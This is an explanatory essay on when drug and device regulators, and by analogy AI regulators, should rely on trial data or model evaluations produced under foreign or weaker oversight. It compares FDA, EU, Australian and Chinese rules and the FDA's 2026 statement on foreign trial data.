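# When regulators should rely on evidence from trials and AI evaluations run under foreign or weaker oversight

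## How evidence from abroad reaches a regulator

Before a company may sell a new medicine, a regulator has to judge whether it works and whether its benefits justify its harms. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Regulators rely mainly on clinical trials in people, many of whom live outside the country where the company hopes to sell the medicine. A 2010 US government audit found that 78 percent of participants in trials supporting FDA applications were overseas, according to Psychiatric News' *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites*. China's share of the world's trials has grown since.

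Regulators often use data, inspections or decisions from another authority's system, a practice called reliance. It becomes contentious when that system has weaker oversight, meaning fewer or looser checks on a test than the receiving regulator would impose. Most of the experience with this problem comes from medicines, and the easiest way to see where the checks occur is to follow one drug through them.

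### One drug, from the first dose to a US application

Suppose a small company owns a tablet for kidney disease, has tested it in animals, and wants to give it to people for the first time at a hospital abroad. The company is the trial's sponsor, which means it takes responsibility for the trial. The doctor who runs the trial at the hospital is the investigator.

Trials of a new drug generally have three phases, defined in US federal regulations under *Investigational New Drug Application* (eCFR, 2026). In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to humans for the first time, usually 20 to 80 people, to learn what the body does with it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in patients with the disease, typically no more than several hundred. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand people to gather the fuller evidence on benefit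 and risk needed for approval.

If the company wanted to run phase 1 in the United States, it would first have to file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the plan for the trial and the results so far, including those from animals. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA issues a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already under way. In phase 1, the FDA's reviewers focus on participants' safety. From phase 2 onwards, they also assess whether the trial is designed well enough to produce data that could support an approval. The company must then send the FDA an annual report that includes a list of the participants who died and those who dropped out in association with an adverse event.

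A company running a trial abroad doesn't need an IND. If it chooses to run the trial under one, the US requirements apply unless the FDA waives them, as the FDA official Kassa Ayalew explains in a slide presentation, *International Clinical Trials*. Otherwise, the first check is the local drug regulator, whose role depends on local law. Some countries require approval before any trial of a new drug. Others let certain trials start without it. In China, for example, a hospital or doctor can begin an investigator-initiated trial without the drug regulator's permission.

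A sponsor that hopes to sell a drug in America or Europe will want its trial to meet good clinical practice (GCP), the international standard for running trials, whatever local law requires. The standard aims to protect the people in a trial and make its results reliable, and its stated purpose is to help regulators accept each other's trial data. The current text comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common technical rules. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the European version as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Until 2008, the FDA judged foreign trials outside an IND partly by the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of medical ethics. FDA's *Human Subject Protection; Foreign Clinical Studies Not Conducted Under an Investigational New Drug Application*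 (2008) explains that the Declaration condemns badly conducted trials but gives no guidance on how to make sure a trial is conducted properly. GCP gives that guidance, including details of who should monitor what.

Under GCP the hospital cannot enrol anyone until an ethics committee (usually called an institutional review board in the United States) has approved the trial. The EMA text recommends at least five members, including one from outside the medical sciences and one with no tie to the hospital, and allows only members independent of the investigator and sponsor to vote. The committee reads the protocol (the trial's detailed plan), the consent forms, the recruitment advertisements, the investigator's qualifications and any plan to pay participants. It must review the trial again at intervals while it runs. These reviews are mostly of documents, and the committee's listed duties do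 not include comparing the reported results with patients' charts.

The sponsor's monitors do that job, either by visiting the hospital or working remotely. They confirm that each participant was eligible and gave consent before joining. They check samples of the reported data against source records, such as medical notes and laboratory printouts, and look for oddities such as an unexpected lack of variability, which can be a sign that somebody made the numbers up. Monitors get closer to the raw data than anyone else outside the hospital, but they work for the company that wants the tablet to succeed. The sponsor may also commission a separate audit of the whole trial. Regulators do not normally see the audit report because, under the guideline, they should not request one routinely, so that auditors can stay frank. Access is reserved for cases such as suspected serious violations.

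Suppose phase 1 goes well, the company runs the later phases, some of them also abroad, and it then applies to sell the tablet in the United States. The FDA can use the foreign trials if they followed GCP and its inspectors can check them on site. Besides the results, the company has to send a description of the hospital, the name of the ethics committee and a summary of its decision, an account of how participants gave consent and what incentives they received, and an explanation of how the sponsor monitored the work.

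Inspectors are the last check, and they visit only a few hospitals. The FDA's centre for biological products usually inspects three to five investigators' sites for each marketing application, according to an FDA presentation on its inspections. The agency picks sites by risk, considering how many patients a site contributed, whether its results look out of line, and what earlier inspections found. According to Ayalew's *International Clinical Trials*, an earlier version of the slides, a foreign site is likely to be inspected when the application contains only foreign data, when foreign and domestic results conflict, or when fraud is suspected. Inspectors do the same checks abroad as in the United States. They compare the data in the application with the source documents, check the signed consent forms, see whether staff kept to the protocol, and account for the drug supply. By Ayalew's count,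 about 21 percent of the roughly 8,500 such inspections between 2012 and 2022 took place outside the United States.

The FDA can inspect a foreign hospital because the company chose to submit the trial data, and by then the participants have long since taken the drug. The FDA can still check whether the records are true, if they were kept, but it is too late to prevent a starting dose that was too high.

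### Four ways oversight can be weaker

People who complain of weak oversight abroad may have any of several failures in mind, and these do different kinds of damage.

When a country doesn't require its drug regulator to approve a trial before it starts, the main danger is to the participants. If the kidney tablet damaged the livers of dogs at a certain dose, there may be no official toxicologist to ask why the first human dose is so close to it. The data could still be accurate, since a hospital can carefully record a reckless trial. But without a filing, a regulator may not know that the trial exists. In 2010 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, published *Challenges to FDA's Ability To Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials*, the audit behind the 78 percent figure. The audit warned that the FDA might not know about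 some early trials, because sponsors were running more of them abroad without INDs. If nobody outside the company knows about a trial, a bad result may never be disclosed. GCP asks sponsors to register trials in public databases, which reduces this problem to the extent that they comply.

Ethics review can also be weak, because the committee lacks experience, depends on the hospital's goodwill, or approves the trial and never looks at it again. Here too the participants bear most of the risk. The consent form may leave out a known side effect, or the payment may be so large that poor people feel unable to refuse. HHS OIG's *The Globalization of Clinical Trials* raised concerns about weak review in 2001. It noted that the number of countries with investigators in the FDA's records had risen from 28 in 1990 to 79 in 1999, and that many of the countries into which sponsors had expanded seemed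 to have little experience of trials. A trade article from the same year, *There is no place like home for clinical research*, summarised the lesson as foreign boards having less experience and monitoring trials less. These findings are too old to describe any particular country now, but they show that a committee can meet a regulator's formal requirements while doing little.

Infrequent inspections make trial data less trustworthy. An investigator who invents blood-pressure readings, or is careless with them, may get past a monitor, and occasional visits from an official give both of them a reason to take care. The regulator receiving the data can make up for only part of the missing inspection. HHS auditors found that, for applications the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008, its inspectors had visited 1.9 percent of domestic sites and 0.7 percent of foreign ones. Even the domestic rate is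 low, and inspection works at home partly because there are other checks. A regulator that inspects fewer than one foreign site in a hundred depends heavily on whoever else oversaw the trial.

Finally, there may be no real penalty for submitting false data. Under an IND, the FDA can move to shut down a sponsor's trials if the filing contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits material information that the rules require (eCFR). But the FDA has no regulatory authority outside the United States, Ayalew notes, and although it writes to foreign investigators after serious breaches, those letters don't carry the meaning they would for an American investigator. It can refuse the data, which hurts the sponsor, but punishing the person who falsified them is up to the local authorities. Where those authorities do nothing, data are more likely to be falsified or left out. Omission is perhaps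 the greater risk, because leaving out an inconvenient patient, or an entire inconvenient trial, takes much less work than inventing a patient, which also leaves traces in the records.

A country can be strict in one of these respects and lax in another, such as having a demanding approval process but hardly any inspectors. The remedies also differ. A receiving regulator that is worried about fabricated numbers can send its own inspectors or ask for the raw records. A regulator worried about harm to participants can't protect them once the trial is over, and can only refuse the data in the hope of discouraging similar trials. Omissions are a problem for both regulators, because inspectors can use a hospital's files to find a patient left out of the application, but not a trial that no one has mentioned.

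### Relying on data and relying on decisions

In the kidney tablet case, the FDA relied on foreign data. It assessed the results of the trials abroad itself, without asking whether the local regulator had approved the tablet, and it could have rejected the drug even if it had already been on sale there. A regulator can go further and rely on another regulator's decision. This saves it some or all of the work of review, but adds a different risk, that the other regulator misread the evidence or applied a lower standard for approval.

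Officials often reserve the word reliance for this second practice. *Good reliance practices and examples pharmacovigilance and lot release* (2020), a World Health Organization presentation, defines it as an authority giving significant weight to another authority's assessments, or to other authoritative information, while remaining responsible for its own decision. The degree of reliance varies. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, describes a shortened route in Singapore for devices that certain foreign regulators have already approved. The Singapore authority takes the earlier review into account, but it can still ask for more information and makes the final decision. Recognition goes further, because the authority accepts the foreign decision with little or no review of its own. When two authorities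 agree to do this for each other's tests, inspections or certificates, the arrangement is called mutual recognition.

Relying on a foreign inspection falls between using a foreign trial and accepting a foreign approval. In a programme that IMDRF also describes, a single audit of a device factory serves several countries, but each still makes its own decision about the device. A regulator might reasonably trust a foreign inspectorate to check whether a hospital's records are genuine but distrust the same country's judgement about which drugs are worth approving. Arguments against accepting another country's approvals therefore don't by themselves count against using its trials, or vice versa.

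### AI evaluations

A similar situation now arises with AI evaluations, which are structured tests of AI models. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. For example, testers might give it a series of computer-security exercises and count how many it solves. A safety evaluation checks whether the model or its safeguards behave acceptably, for instance whether the model refuses to help a user who wants to make a weapon. The developer, the company that builds the model, usually runs most of these tests. Outside organisations run some, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

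A developer can build and test a model in California and offer it to customers in Paris. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI models, may then have to judge the model on evaluations run in the United States under whatever checks American law imposed. Like the FDA with the kidney tablet, it has to decide how much to trust results from a company that wants to sell the product.

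### Five views

There are five main views about when regulators should use such evidence. The most permissive is that they should welcome data gathered under lighter rules, because those rules let useful research happen sooner. A more cautious view is that they should accept data from anywhere, provided they can verify them. A third is that they should rely only on evidence from countries whose oversight is equivalent to their own, and a fourth is that they should refuse some foreign evidence outright, however good it looks. The fifth is that they should require proof that a result found in one population or setting holds in the one they are responsible for. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether weaker oversight makes data less reliable, whether a regulator can check a test from a distance, and whether accepting the results draws trials to the places with the fewest rules.

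## The case for accepting any data that can be verified

Under US law, the FDA accepts a study from any foreign country if the people who ran it followed good clinical practice (GCP) and the agency can check their work.

The argument for this approach is that hospitals in the same country differ a great deal, so a trial's location is a poor guide to whether its records were kept honestly. If regulators refused a sound trial, somebody would also have to run it again, which could take years and would expose a second group of patients to an experimental drug to learn something already known. When the FDA adopted its current rule in 2008, it argued that good foreign data could help bring useful treatments to patients sooner and show how a drug affects a more varied group of people.

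### The conditions for drugs

The rule, 21 CFR 312.120, applies to foreign trials run without an investigational new drug application (IND). A sponsor must meet the rule's conditions before the FDA will accept such a trial in support of an application.

The trial must be well designed and well conducted. A sponsor that wants to use the trial as evidence that the drug works must also show that it was "adequate and well controlled", the same standard that US law sets for domestic trials.

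The investigators must also have followed GCP. The FDA wrote its own definition of GCP because it didn't want a regulation to depend on a document that others could change, and because some countries use comparable standards. A trial that follows the International Council for Harmonisation's guideline qualifies. The definition requires ethics review and consent, but it waives consent in life-threatening situations if the ethics committee finds in advance that obtaining it isn't feasible. The committee doesn't need the membership that US law requires of American committees, or approval from the host government.

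The FDA can refuse accurate results if the investigators obtained them without proper consent, because good clinical practice (GCP) covers the treatment of participants as well as the accuracy of the data. Someone who cared only about accuracy would accept those results.

Finally, the FDA must be able to validate the data through an on-site inspection if it thinks one is necessary. It doesn't have to inspect every site, and it accepts many foreign trials at hospitals its inspectors have never visited. If a foreign law forbids the sponsor from disclosing patients' records, the sponsor and the FDA have to agree on another way to validate the data before the agency can rely on it.

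For most sites, then, the FDA depends on paperwork from the sponsor, which must supply eleven kinds of information. These include the details of the hospital, ethics review, consent, incentives and monitoring that the kidney tablet's owner had to send. The sponsor must also provide the investigator's qualifications, the drug's composition, a detailed summary of the protocol and results, and evidence that the trial was adequate and well controlled. If the FDA asks for patients' case records, the sponsor must send those too. It must also describe how it trained the investigators and say whether they promised in writing to follow GCP.

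The FDA rejected companies' requests to simply declare that they had followed the international guideline, or to give the trial's number in a European database. Still, most of what it does require is the sponsor's own description of its conduct. The sponsor only has to state that the ethics committee meets the FDA's definition, and it can keep the members' names in its own files unless the agency asks for them. The committee must keep reviewing the trial, but the sponsor doesn't have to submit proof that it did. The FDA estimated that the documentation would take at most 32 hours per trial, at about $30 an hour, so a careless sponsor could probably produce papers much like a careful one's for less than $1,000.

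If a trial doesn't meet these conditions, the company must still submit the results where other FDA rules require them. The FDA won't count the trial as support for the drug, but it will check the data for safety problems. The FDA can also waive any of the conditions if it finds that doing so would serve public health. One commenter worried that this put the public's interest ahead of the participants'. The agency replied that it needed some discretion to avoid inappropriate results, and gave the example of an older trial that had met the previous rule but missed a technicality in the new one.

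### Devices, and the European test

The FDA took the same approach to medical devices in *Human Subject Protection; Acceptance of Data From Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2018). The device rule, 21 CFR 812.28, covers most kinds of application, from requests to begin a device trial to premarket approval, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *FDA Issues Final Rule on Data Acceptance from Clinical Investigations*. Its definition of GCP is consistent with the drug rule's, and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that sponsors may choose which GCP standard to follow. The device rule is somewhat less strict. Sponsors who did not follow GCP may explain why and describe what they did to keep the data credible and the participants safe, as the consultancy ProPharma's *FDA's Final Rule Sets GCP Standards for Medical Device Trials* notes. A drug sponsor who did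 not follow GCP would have to ask for a waiver.

The European Union applies a different test in Article 25(5) of its Clinical Trials Regulation (Regulation 536/2014). When a sponsor asks to run a trial in the EU and cites an earlier trial from outside it, the earlier trial must have followed principles equivalent to the regulation's own on the rights and safety of participants and on the reliability and robustness of the data. The benchmark is EU law, whereas the FDA uses a definition it designed to fit many national systems. Article 25(5) also doesn't make acceptance depend on whether European inspectors can visit the hospital.

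In practice the two tests may often give the same result, because a trial that follows the international GCP guideline would probably pass both. Both depend on how a particular trial was run, not on how good the host country's regulator is. One commenter on the 2008 rule suggested that sponsors should be able to show instead that the host country's laws already enforce GCP. The FDA answered that this was unnecessary, because if the country adhered to GCP and the trial complied, the trial's own documents should reflect that.

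### Why the FDA dropped the Declaration of Helsinki

Before 2008, a foreign trial outside an IND had to follow either the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki or the laws of the host country, whichever protected participants more. The FDA proposed replacing this requirement with GCP in June 2004, received 32 comments, and published the final rule in April 2008.

The FDA argued that GCP gives more practical instructions than the Declaration of Helsinki, but it also objected to tying its rules to a text it didn't control. The World Medical Association had already replaced the 1989 version, and the US government could not endorse the 2000 version. One paragraph of the 2000 version called for testing a new treatment against the best existing one, and allowed a placebo where no proven treatment existed. The FDA considered this inconsistent with the standard for trials that Congress had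 set. Another paragraph called for giving participants access, after the trial, to the best treatment it had identified, which the FDA considered a matter of health policy outside its mission.

Several commenters feared that the change would hurt people in poor countries, and the placebo dispute shows why. A company might test a drug against a placebo in a country where most patients can't afford the proven treatment. If an ethics committee approved the trial and the patients consented, the trial could satisfy the FDA's definition of GCP while conflicting with the 2000 Declaration. The FDA answered that GCP already requires sponsors to protect participants' rights, safety and well-being, and that a rule on foreign data was the wrong place to debate placebos. That may have been a reasonable limit on the rulemaking, but it didn't address the concern about these patients.

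Some commenters thought the Declaration more legitimate because 82 national medical associations backed it, while regulators and drug companies had written the GCP guideline. The FDA answered this objection better, pointing out that American trials under an IND didn't have to follow the Declaration either. Others asked why the FDA couldn't require both texts, since the GCP guideline didn't address conflicts of interest or the publication of results. The agency cited its separate rules on investigators' financial interests and a 2007 law on publishing results.

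Because the new rule no longer mentioned local law, some commenters also worried that the FDA could accept data from a trial that had broken it. The FDA replied that the host country could refuse or stop an illegal trial, and that anyone following the international GCP guideline would have to obey local law. The first answer offers little reassurance where the host country rarely enforces its laws, and the second doesn't cover sponsors who use another standard, which they could do because the FDA had declined to make the guideline binding.

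Criticism continued after the rule came out. Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reported that health advocates thought it weakened ethical protections. On the blog of PRIM&R, a research-ethics association, Amy Davis defended the FDA's choice, arguing that regulators should control the standards they enforce and that GCP sets a clear minimum that any country may exceed. That is true, but if a country adds no protections of its own, people there have only the GCP minimum.

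The 2008 rule probably changed paperwork more than trials. The FDA interviewed seven companies that had submitted foreign studies, and all of them said they already followed GCP. The agency had also accepted foreign studies from outside the IND system under the old rule, and it estimated from late-1990s figures that companies were running about 575 of them a year for eventual submission. Some later accounts make the change sound larger. For example, Bollyky (2026) told the US House of Representatives that it opened the door to such data.

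### Penpulimab

In April 2025 the FDA approved penpulimab, an antibody from the Chinese company Akeso for cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat. The agency's review file records inspections of investigators in China, including three for a phase 2 trial run entirely in that country, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*. The FDA was willing to consider the trial despite its location, but it didn't rely on the paperwork alone.

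This is how the rule is supposed to work, but penpulimab is a favourable example. The company was seeking approval, so the FDA had a strong reason to inspect, and its inspectors were able to do so. An early trial that plays a minor part in an application is less likely to get the same attention.

Drugs tested almost entirely abroad now reach the US market fairly often. *Acceptance of Clinical Studies Conducted in Non-US Settings by the FDA* examined approvals from 2023 and 2024 in which Americans made up less than 5 percent of the patients in the pivotal trials, on which approval mainly rests. Of 18 submissions, 16 were for conditions with a high unmet need, mostly because the disease was severe or had no effective treatment. The FDA may be readier to accept foreign data when patients have few alternatives, but it's hard to tell without a comparison with other drugs.

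### The statement of September 2026

On 2 September 2026 the heads of the FDA's centres for drugs, biological products, devices and cancer published a joint statement, *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional*. Three patients had recently died in gene-editing and cell-therapy trials in China, and members of Congress were pressing the agency to act. The four officials restated that the FDA must be able to validate trial data, and wrote that this standard "does not depend on geography".

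They also wrote that some foreign sites had refused to let inspectors in. Others had demanded that the FDA first sign agreements that limited the inspection or endorsed unrelated political principles, according to the consultancy newsletter The FDA Group's *The FDA Just Signaled It Will Throw Out Foreign Trial Data* (2026). The officials wrote that the agency won't sign such agreements. If it can't validate the data, it may refuse them even if it has no evidence that anything is wrong, so a hospital with excellent records can become useless to a sponsor if its government or managers keep inspectors out. The FDA can also exclude false data and, if the remaining evidence is too thin, withdraw approval of a drug already on sale.

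FDA officials promised more resources for foreign inspections, which will cover more phase 1 trials and sometimes several trials at one hospital, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026) reported. Reviewers will get more training in spotting suspect data and reporting it to senior staff. The agency also wants to talk to sponsors earlier about where their data come from and whether they ran the trial under an IND. It will publish more of what its inspectors find abroad, "as appropriate", and be more open about sites that deny or restrict access. A month later, it released a broader transparency plan that includes more public access to inspection records, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026).

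None of this adds a legal requirement. As The FDA Group points out, the officials presented their position as an application of existing law. In practice, sponsors now seem much more likely to lose the use of their data if an inspection is obstructed. *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*, in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, welcomed the statement but said the FDA must now follow through.

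Geography still affects whom regulators inspect. The FDA plans to update its criteria for choosing sites to better reflect the risks in particular countries or regions. Regulators can do this and still hold all evidence to a single standard, as tax inspectors can audit some trades more often without changing the tax rate. But sponsors in some countries will face more checks than sponsors elsewhere with equally good records.

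The FDA also wants more early research to return to the United States, which gives it another motive for looking harder at foreign trials. The officials denied that the statement was protectionist and wrote that many foreign institutions produce excellent data. A senior FDA representative told BioSpace, a biotechnology news outlet, that the agency wanted a level playing field, so that companies couldn't cut corners, or appear to, by moving abroad. According to Goodwin, the agency has proposed halving the application fee for some drugs whose phase 1 trials are based in the United States. A company could reasonably wonder whether closer inspection is partly meant to make foreign trials less attractive.

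### What checking can't do

This approach depends on how much checking the FDA does. The agency has historically visited very few foreign sites and acknowledges in its guidance that limited resources restrict foreign inspections, according to the law firm Foley Hoag's *When FDA Oversees Trials Overseas* (2026). The senior representative told BioSpace that the FDA has since added inspectors in China and elsewhere. But Charlie Paterson of PA Consulting told Applied Clinical Trials that the agency had reduced capacity and heavy staff turnover in 2025.

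The possibility of an FDA inspection gives investigators some reason to be honest, even if the agency doesn't inspect everyone. But deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught and on the penalty, and the FDA has limited power to punish investigators abroad. In 2008, the agency considered changing its inspection strategy instead of adopting the GCP rule, but decided that this would not ensure compliance, because GCP works by making everyone involved in a trial responsible for it.

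Consent is harder to verify than data. An inspector can confirm that a signed form exists, but can't reconstruct what the doctor told the patient three years earlier. According to Pink Sheet's *First-in-China Trials May Be Counterproductive for Sponsors*, an official at the FDA's centre for biological products was worried about whether investigators in trials that start in China discuss alternative treatments with patients and explain unfamiliar risks. In the September statement, the four FDA officials singled out early trials in places where political conditions or human rights abuses cast doubt on whether people could refuse. An inspector can't tell from a signature whether it was obtained under pressure. If the FDA discounts a signature because of where the hospital is, the agency is judging the trial partly on where the data came from, not only on what it can verify.

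A later check also cannot undo harm to participants. The three deaths in China occurred in investigator-initiated trials and became public only through foreign media reports that began in late July 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Patient Deaths in China Trials Spur US Demand for FDA Scrutiny* (2026). Inspectors might eventually establish whether the hospitals kept accurate records and the ethics committees did their work. But under section 312.120 the FDA judges a trial only when somebody submits it, and a hospital exploring a scientific idea may never submit its trial.

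The threat of refusal does give some protection in advance. A company that plans from the start to sell its drug in America has a reason to avoid a reckless trial, because the FDA may reject the results. The threat matters much less to a doctor with no such plans.

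## The case for welcoming data from lighter regimes

Some people think regulators should welcome, not just tolerate, data gathered under lighter rules. They argue that strict countries require work that does little to protect participants, so a trial run without it can be just as safe and can start sooner. A regulator that accepts the results lets its own patients share the benefit. The usual example is Australia, where trials rarely need the drug regulator's approval before they begin.

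### How a trial starts in Australia

Suppose the company with the kidney tablet runs its first trial in Melbourne. A foreign company can't legally sponsor a trial in Australia, so it needs an Australian sponsor, which chooses between two schemes. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines, reviews safety data before the trial under the Clinical Trial Approval scheme but not under the Clinical Trial Notification scheme.

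According to the trial handbook from Australia's TGA, a sponsor using the notification scheme sends the protocol and supporting material directly to an ethics committee. The committee has to judge the scientific design and the risks as well as the ethics. In the United States, the FDA would share that work. If the committee lacks the expertise to assess the product's safety, it can consult outside experts, work with another committee or recommend the approval scheme instead. The hospital decides separately whether to host the trial.

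The sponsor also fills in an online form and pays a fee. According to the TGA's *Clinical Trial Notification (CTN) scheme*, the agency does not evaluate any data at this point. Once the committee and the hospital have agreed, the sponsor can start recruiting without waiting for the agency to acknowledge the form.

The TGA keeps considerable powers after that. It can demand the protocol and the summary of what is known about the drug, and a sponsor who refuses or misleads it commits a crime. It can stop a trial that carries an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury. A sponsor who has to take an urgent safety measure must tell the TGA within 72 hours. The trial must follow the international guideline on good clinical practice, except that Australia's national rules replace the section on ethics committees.

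The approval scheme is meant for riskier or more novel treatments, such as gene therapy. It is compulsory for some products made from living cells, unless earlier use in people supports their safety or a comparable foreign regulator has already approved an equivalent trial. Few sponsors use it, with two trials approved this way last year, according to *Clinical Trials and Good Clinical Practice*, a presentation by two TGA officials (Policinska and Cecchele, 2026).

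Australia's experience is a good argument against requiring the drug regulator to approve every early trial in advance. It is a much weaker argument against other checks, because ethics approval is mandatory there and the regulator can inspect. Bollyky, a health-policy scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations who is critical of American dependence on Chinese trials, made this distinction when he urged Congress to consider a narrow notification pathway like Australia's, limited to well-understood types of drug and first trials that add relatively little risk. Someone could support that pathway and still distrust data from a country where ethics committees defer to the hospital.

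### How a trial starts in China

China has two routes to starting a drug trial. A company that wants to sell a drug applies to the National Medical Products Administration, the drug regulator. Since July 2018, the company has been able to start the trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days of the fee being paid, according to *The China tuberculosis clinical trials consortium network*. A new drug law wrote this tacit approval into statute in 2019. The law also let hospitals qualify as trial sites by filing a record, according to *China's drug clinical trial institution record-keeping system*. *The Rise of Drug Innovation in China* reports that the regulator cut the wait to 30 working days in pilot cities in 2024. That is about six weeks, still slightly longer than the FDA's 30 days.

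The other route is the investigator-initiated trial. Health authorities supervise hospitals that use an unapproved cell therapy as an experimental "medical technology", while the drug regulator supervises cell therapies that companies are developing as drugs. The hospital route is for exploratory, non-commercial work and requires academic and ethics review, according to *Global Panoramic analysis of clinical research in cell therapy*. Developers typically start with an investigator-initiated trial in a single hospital and apply to the drug regulator later, as the *Systematic Review on CAR-T Cell Clinical Trials Up to 2022* explains. This lets them see whether a therapy seems to work in a few patients before they prepare a full application.

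*Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US health department's plan for winning back early research, acknowledges that an interested researcher with funding can start testing some advanced therapies in people in China, while a comparable American trial might wait years. The department adds that this comes with "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". The three recent deaths in China occurred in such trials. In Australia, a doctor who starts a trial of an unapproved drug must notify the Therapeutic Goods Administration and meet the same Good Clinical Practice requirements as a company.

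### Where the speed and cost figures come from

Bollyky told Congress that early trials in China are three to five times faster than in the United States and cost a third to a half as much. He attributed these figures to an April 2026 essay by Yanzhong Huang in the journal Horizons and a May 2025 commentary in STAT by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner.

The FDA's own comparison shows a smaller gap. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, published in August 2026, Karim Mikhail, the acting head of the agency's biologics centre, wrote that phase 1 trials that may take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China. Even at the American upper limit, the Chinese trials are less than three times as fast. Mikhail gave no source for either number.

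HHS reports that a trial in Australia can begin fewer than 70 days after the sponsor submits the final protocol, with regulatory approval in 21 to 28 days. It cites a white paper from Novotech, a contract research firm with an interest in selling trials there. The paper's file name suggests that it dates from 2016. The TGA doesn't approve notified trials, so the 21 to 28 days probably refer to ethics review.

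HHS also says that China gets from early discovery to a trial application 50 to 70 percent faster than the rest of the world, citing the consultancy McKinsey and a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. But that period ends before the first human trial starts, so the figure is weak evidence of how much time lighter oversight of trials saves.

China has advantages besides lighter rules. Bollyky mentions hospitals that can enrol hundreds of patients at a single site, a large contract research industry, tax holidays and cheap loans. Yicai Global's *China's Clinical Trial Registrations Surpass 5,000 for First Time in 2025* reports that the average wait between a trial's approval and its first participant fell by four months in 2025. The regulator had already approved those trials, so something other than its review must have sped up, such as contracting or recruitment. None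 of the headline figures separates the effect of these advantages from the effect of lighter rules.

Most of the delay in the United States also falls outside the FDA's 30-day review. By HHS's count, sponsors take an average of 380 days from requesting a preliminary meeting with the FDA to filing an IND. Ethics review and contract negotiations can then take up to 13 more months. Abolishing the FDA's review would directly save only a month, although it might also spare sponsors much of the work of preparing for it.

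HHS says sponsors do some of that work unnecessarily because the FDA never made clear what it needed for a first trial, so they guess and send too much. Some submit more than six months of data on the drug's stability in storage, when FDA guidance asks only for enough to cover the trial. The agency thinks sponsors could save 6 to 12 months if it asked only for what a phase 1 trial requires. This is probably the best evidence that the stricter system requires too much, because it comes from the people who run that system. The FDA could fix this problem by writing clearer instructions, without giving up its review.

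### Patients who wait

The moral argument for lighter rules is that delaying an effective treatment leaves some people to suffer or die for lack of it. If a trial drug kills a participant, the victim is identifiable and there may be an inquiry, but nobody blames the regulator when a patient dies of a disease a year before a useful drug for it arrives. Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a dangerous trial than holding up a useful one, and may ask for too much.

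The gain from making drugs available sooner can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten drugs entering phase 1 turns out to work, and that each of those saves 1,000 lives a year. Making them available six months sooner would then save an average of 50 lives per drug tested. Many phase 1 trials enrol fewer than 50 people, so the lighter rules would have to be extraordinarily dangerous to cancel the gain.

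Real drugs usually offer less, because many are only slightly better than what patients already have, and the months saved before phase 1 are lost if a regulator later rejects the early data and asks for more. The calculation also adds together harms and benefits that fall on different people. A healthy volunteer takes the risk and gets no treatment, and someone who thinks participants have a right to careful review won't accept that a benefit to strangers makes up for the lack of one. That objection has less force for a dying cancer patient who wants to join a trial, because the same person bears both the risk and the harm of waiting. Mikhail makes a similar point when he warns that Americans may have to travel abroad for experimental treatment.

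Patients outside China have gained from drugs developed there. Vokinger and colleagues give the example of zanubrutinib, a leukaemia drug from a Chinese company that was more effective and safer than an established rival, ibrutinib, in head-to-head phase 3 trials. Fruquintinib, a colorectal cancer drug, won approval in China in 2018 but in the United States only in 2023. Part of that five-year gap may reflect when the company applied and what further trials it ran, rather than regulatory delay. Vokinger and colleagues also want Chinese companies to comply fully with international standards on data integrity, and Chinese regulators to enforce them.

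### Are notified trials as safe?

The argument from delay is much weaker if lighter rules lead to many more injuries. The obvious test is to compare serious injuries per participant in notified trials and in trials that a regulator reviewed first. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Australia, but the TGA should have much of the data, because sponsors must report to it any suspected, unexpected serious reactions at Australian sites.

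Inspection results are the nearest substitute. TGA's *Good Clinical Practice (GCP) Inspection Program 2025* (2026) covers 21 inspections that year, involving 31 notified trials. Inspectors graded each site in five areas. Across the 105 grades, they found no problem in 56 cases, minor deficiencies in 32 and major ones in 17. None was critical, the most serious grade, and no site had a deficiency under the heading of safeguarding participants' safety and well-being. Record-keeping was the weakest area. The major deficiencies included giving the treatment to a participant who wasn't eligible and using consent forms that didn't mention compensation for injury.

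All the major deficiencies in trial management concerned the duties of investigators who sponsored their own trials. The sample is small, but it suggests that doctors who sponsor their own trials need more supervision, and China's hospital route depends on such doctors.

These results are reassuring about Australian hospitals, but they can't show whether notification is as safe as approval, because the TGA inspected no trials from the approval scheme in 2025. The TGA also gave sites notice of every visit. The programme is still young, with inspections beginning only in August 2022. The government amended the regulations in late 2019 to make clear that inspection powers covered notified trials, according to LabOnline's *Are you ready for the TGA's GCP inspection program?*. The programme also doesn't cover sponsors or ethics committees, as Policinska and Cecchele note, even though those committees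 do most of the advance review under the notification scheme.

*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* reports that serious harm is rare in phase 1 trials of non-cancer drugs in healthy volunteers, although severe cases have occurred. This supports the case for lighter rules, because an extra review can prevent only the few injuries that would otherwise happen. It also means a country could run lightly reviewed trials for years before anyone could tell whether they were more dangerous. Britain might be a useful comparison, because phase 1 trials there were not regulated until May 2004, according to the *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022* report.

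### What the United States has borrowed

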